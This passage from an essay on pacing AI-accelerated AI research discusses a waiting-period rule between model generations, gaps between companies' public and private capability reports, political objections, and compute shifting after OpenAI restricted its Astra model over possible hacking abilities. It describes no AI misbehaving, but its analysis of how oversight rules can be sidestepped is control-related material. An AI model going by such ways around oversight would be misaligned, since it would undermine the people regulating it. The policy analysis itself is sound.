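The rule has little effect while AI research is slow and restrains it more as it speeds up, as a stabilising limit should. It would allow only about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait, however quickly AI could build its successor. But the wait doesn't limit how much stronger each generation can be. A company could also try to divide its progress into steps too small to count as "much stronger", so the definition of that term would matter as much as the number of days.

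Such a rule depends on outsiders knowing how capable the newest models are, and this year's record is discouraging. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report added that the factor plausibly did exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Evaluators inside companies would narrow the gap between what companies and outsiders know only if the companies couldn't redact their findings.

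Other objections are political. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. The November proposals partly address this concern because they would give the government the power to block training, but a rule that slows everyone could still protect the leading company. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

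A more practical difficulty is that a limit on one model can push activity towards others. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction slowed work on the riskiest model, as intended, but these figures imply that the total computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

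A cap on all computing power used for AI research, the kind of rule Tadepalli's argument favours, would leave less room for this. Compute moved from one model to another would still count towards the cap, much as the limited sugar in the chemostat bounded both strains together. But unlike cells, which always need sugar to grow, AI systems can improve on the same chips through better software. The equation for A already holds experiment compute fixed, and A still grows without limit at every value of β in the table. A lower cap would slow that growth and give people more time to check each model.
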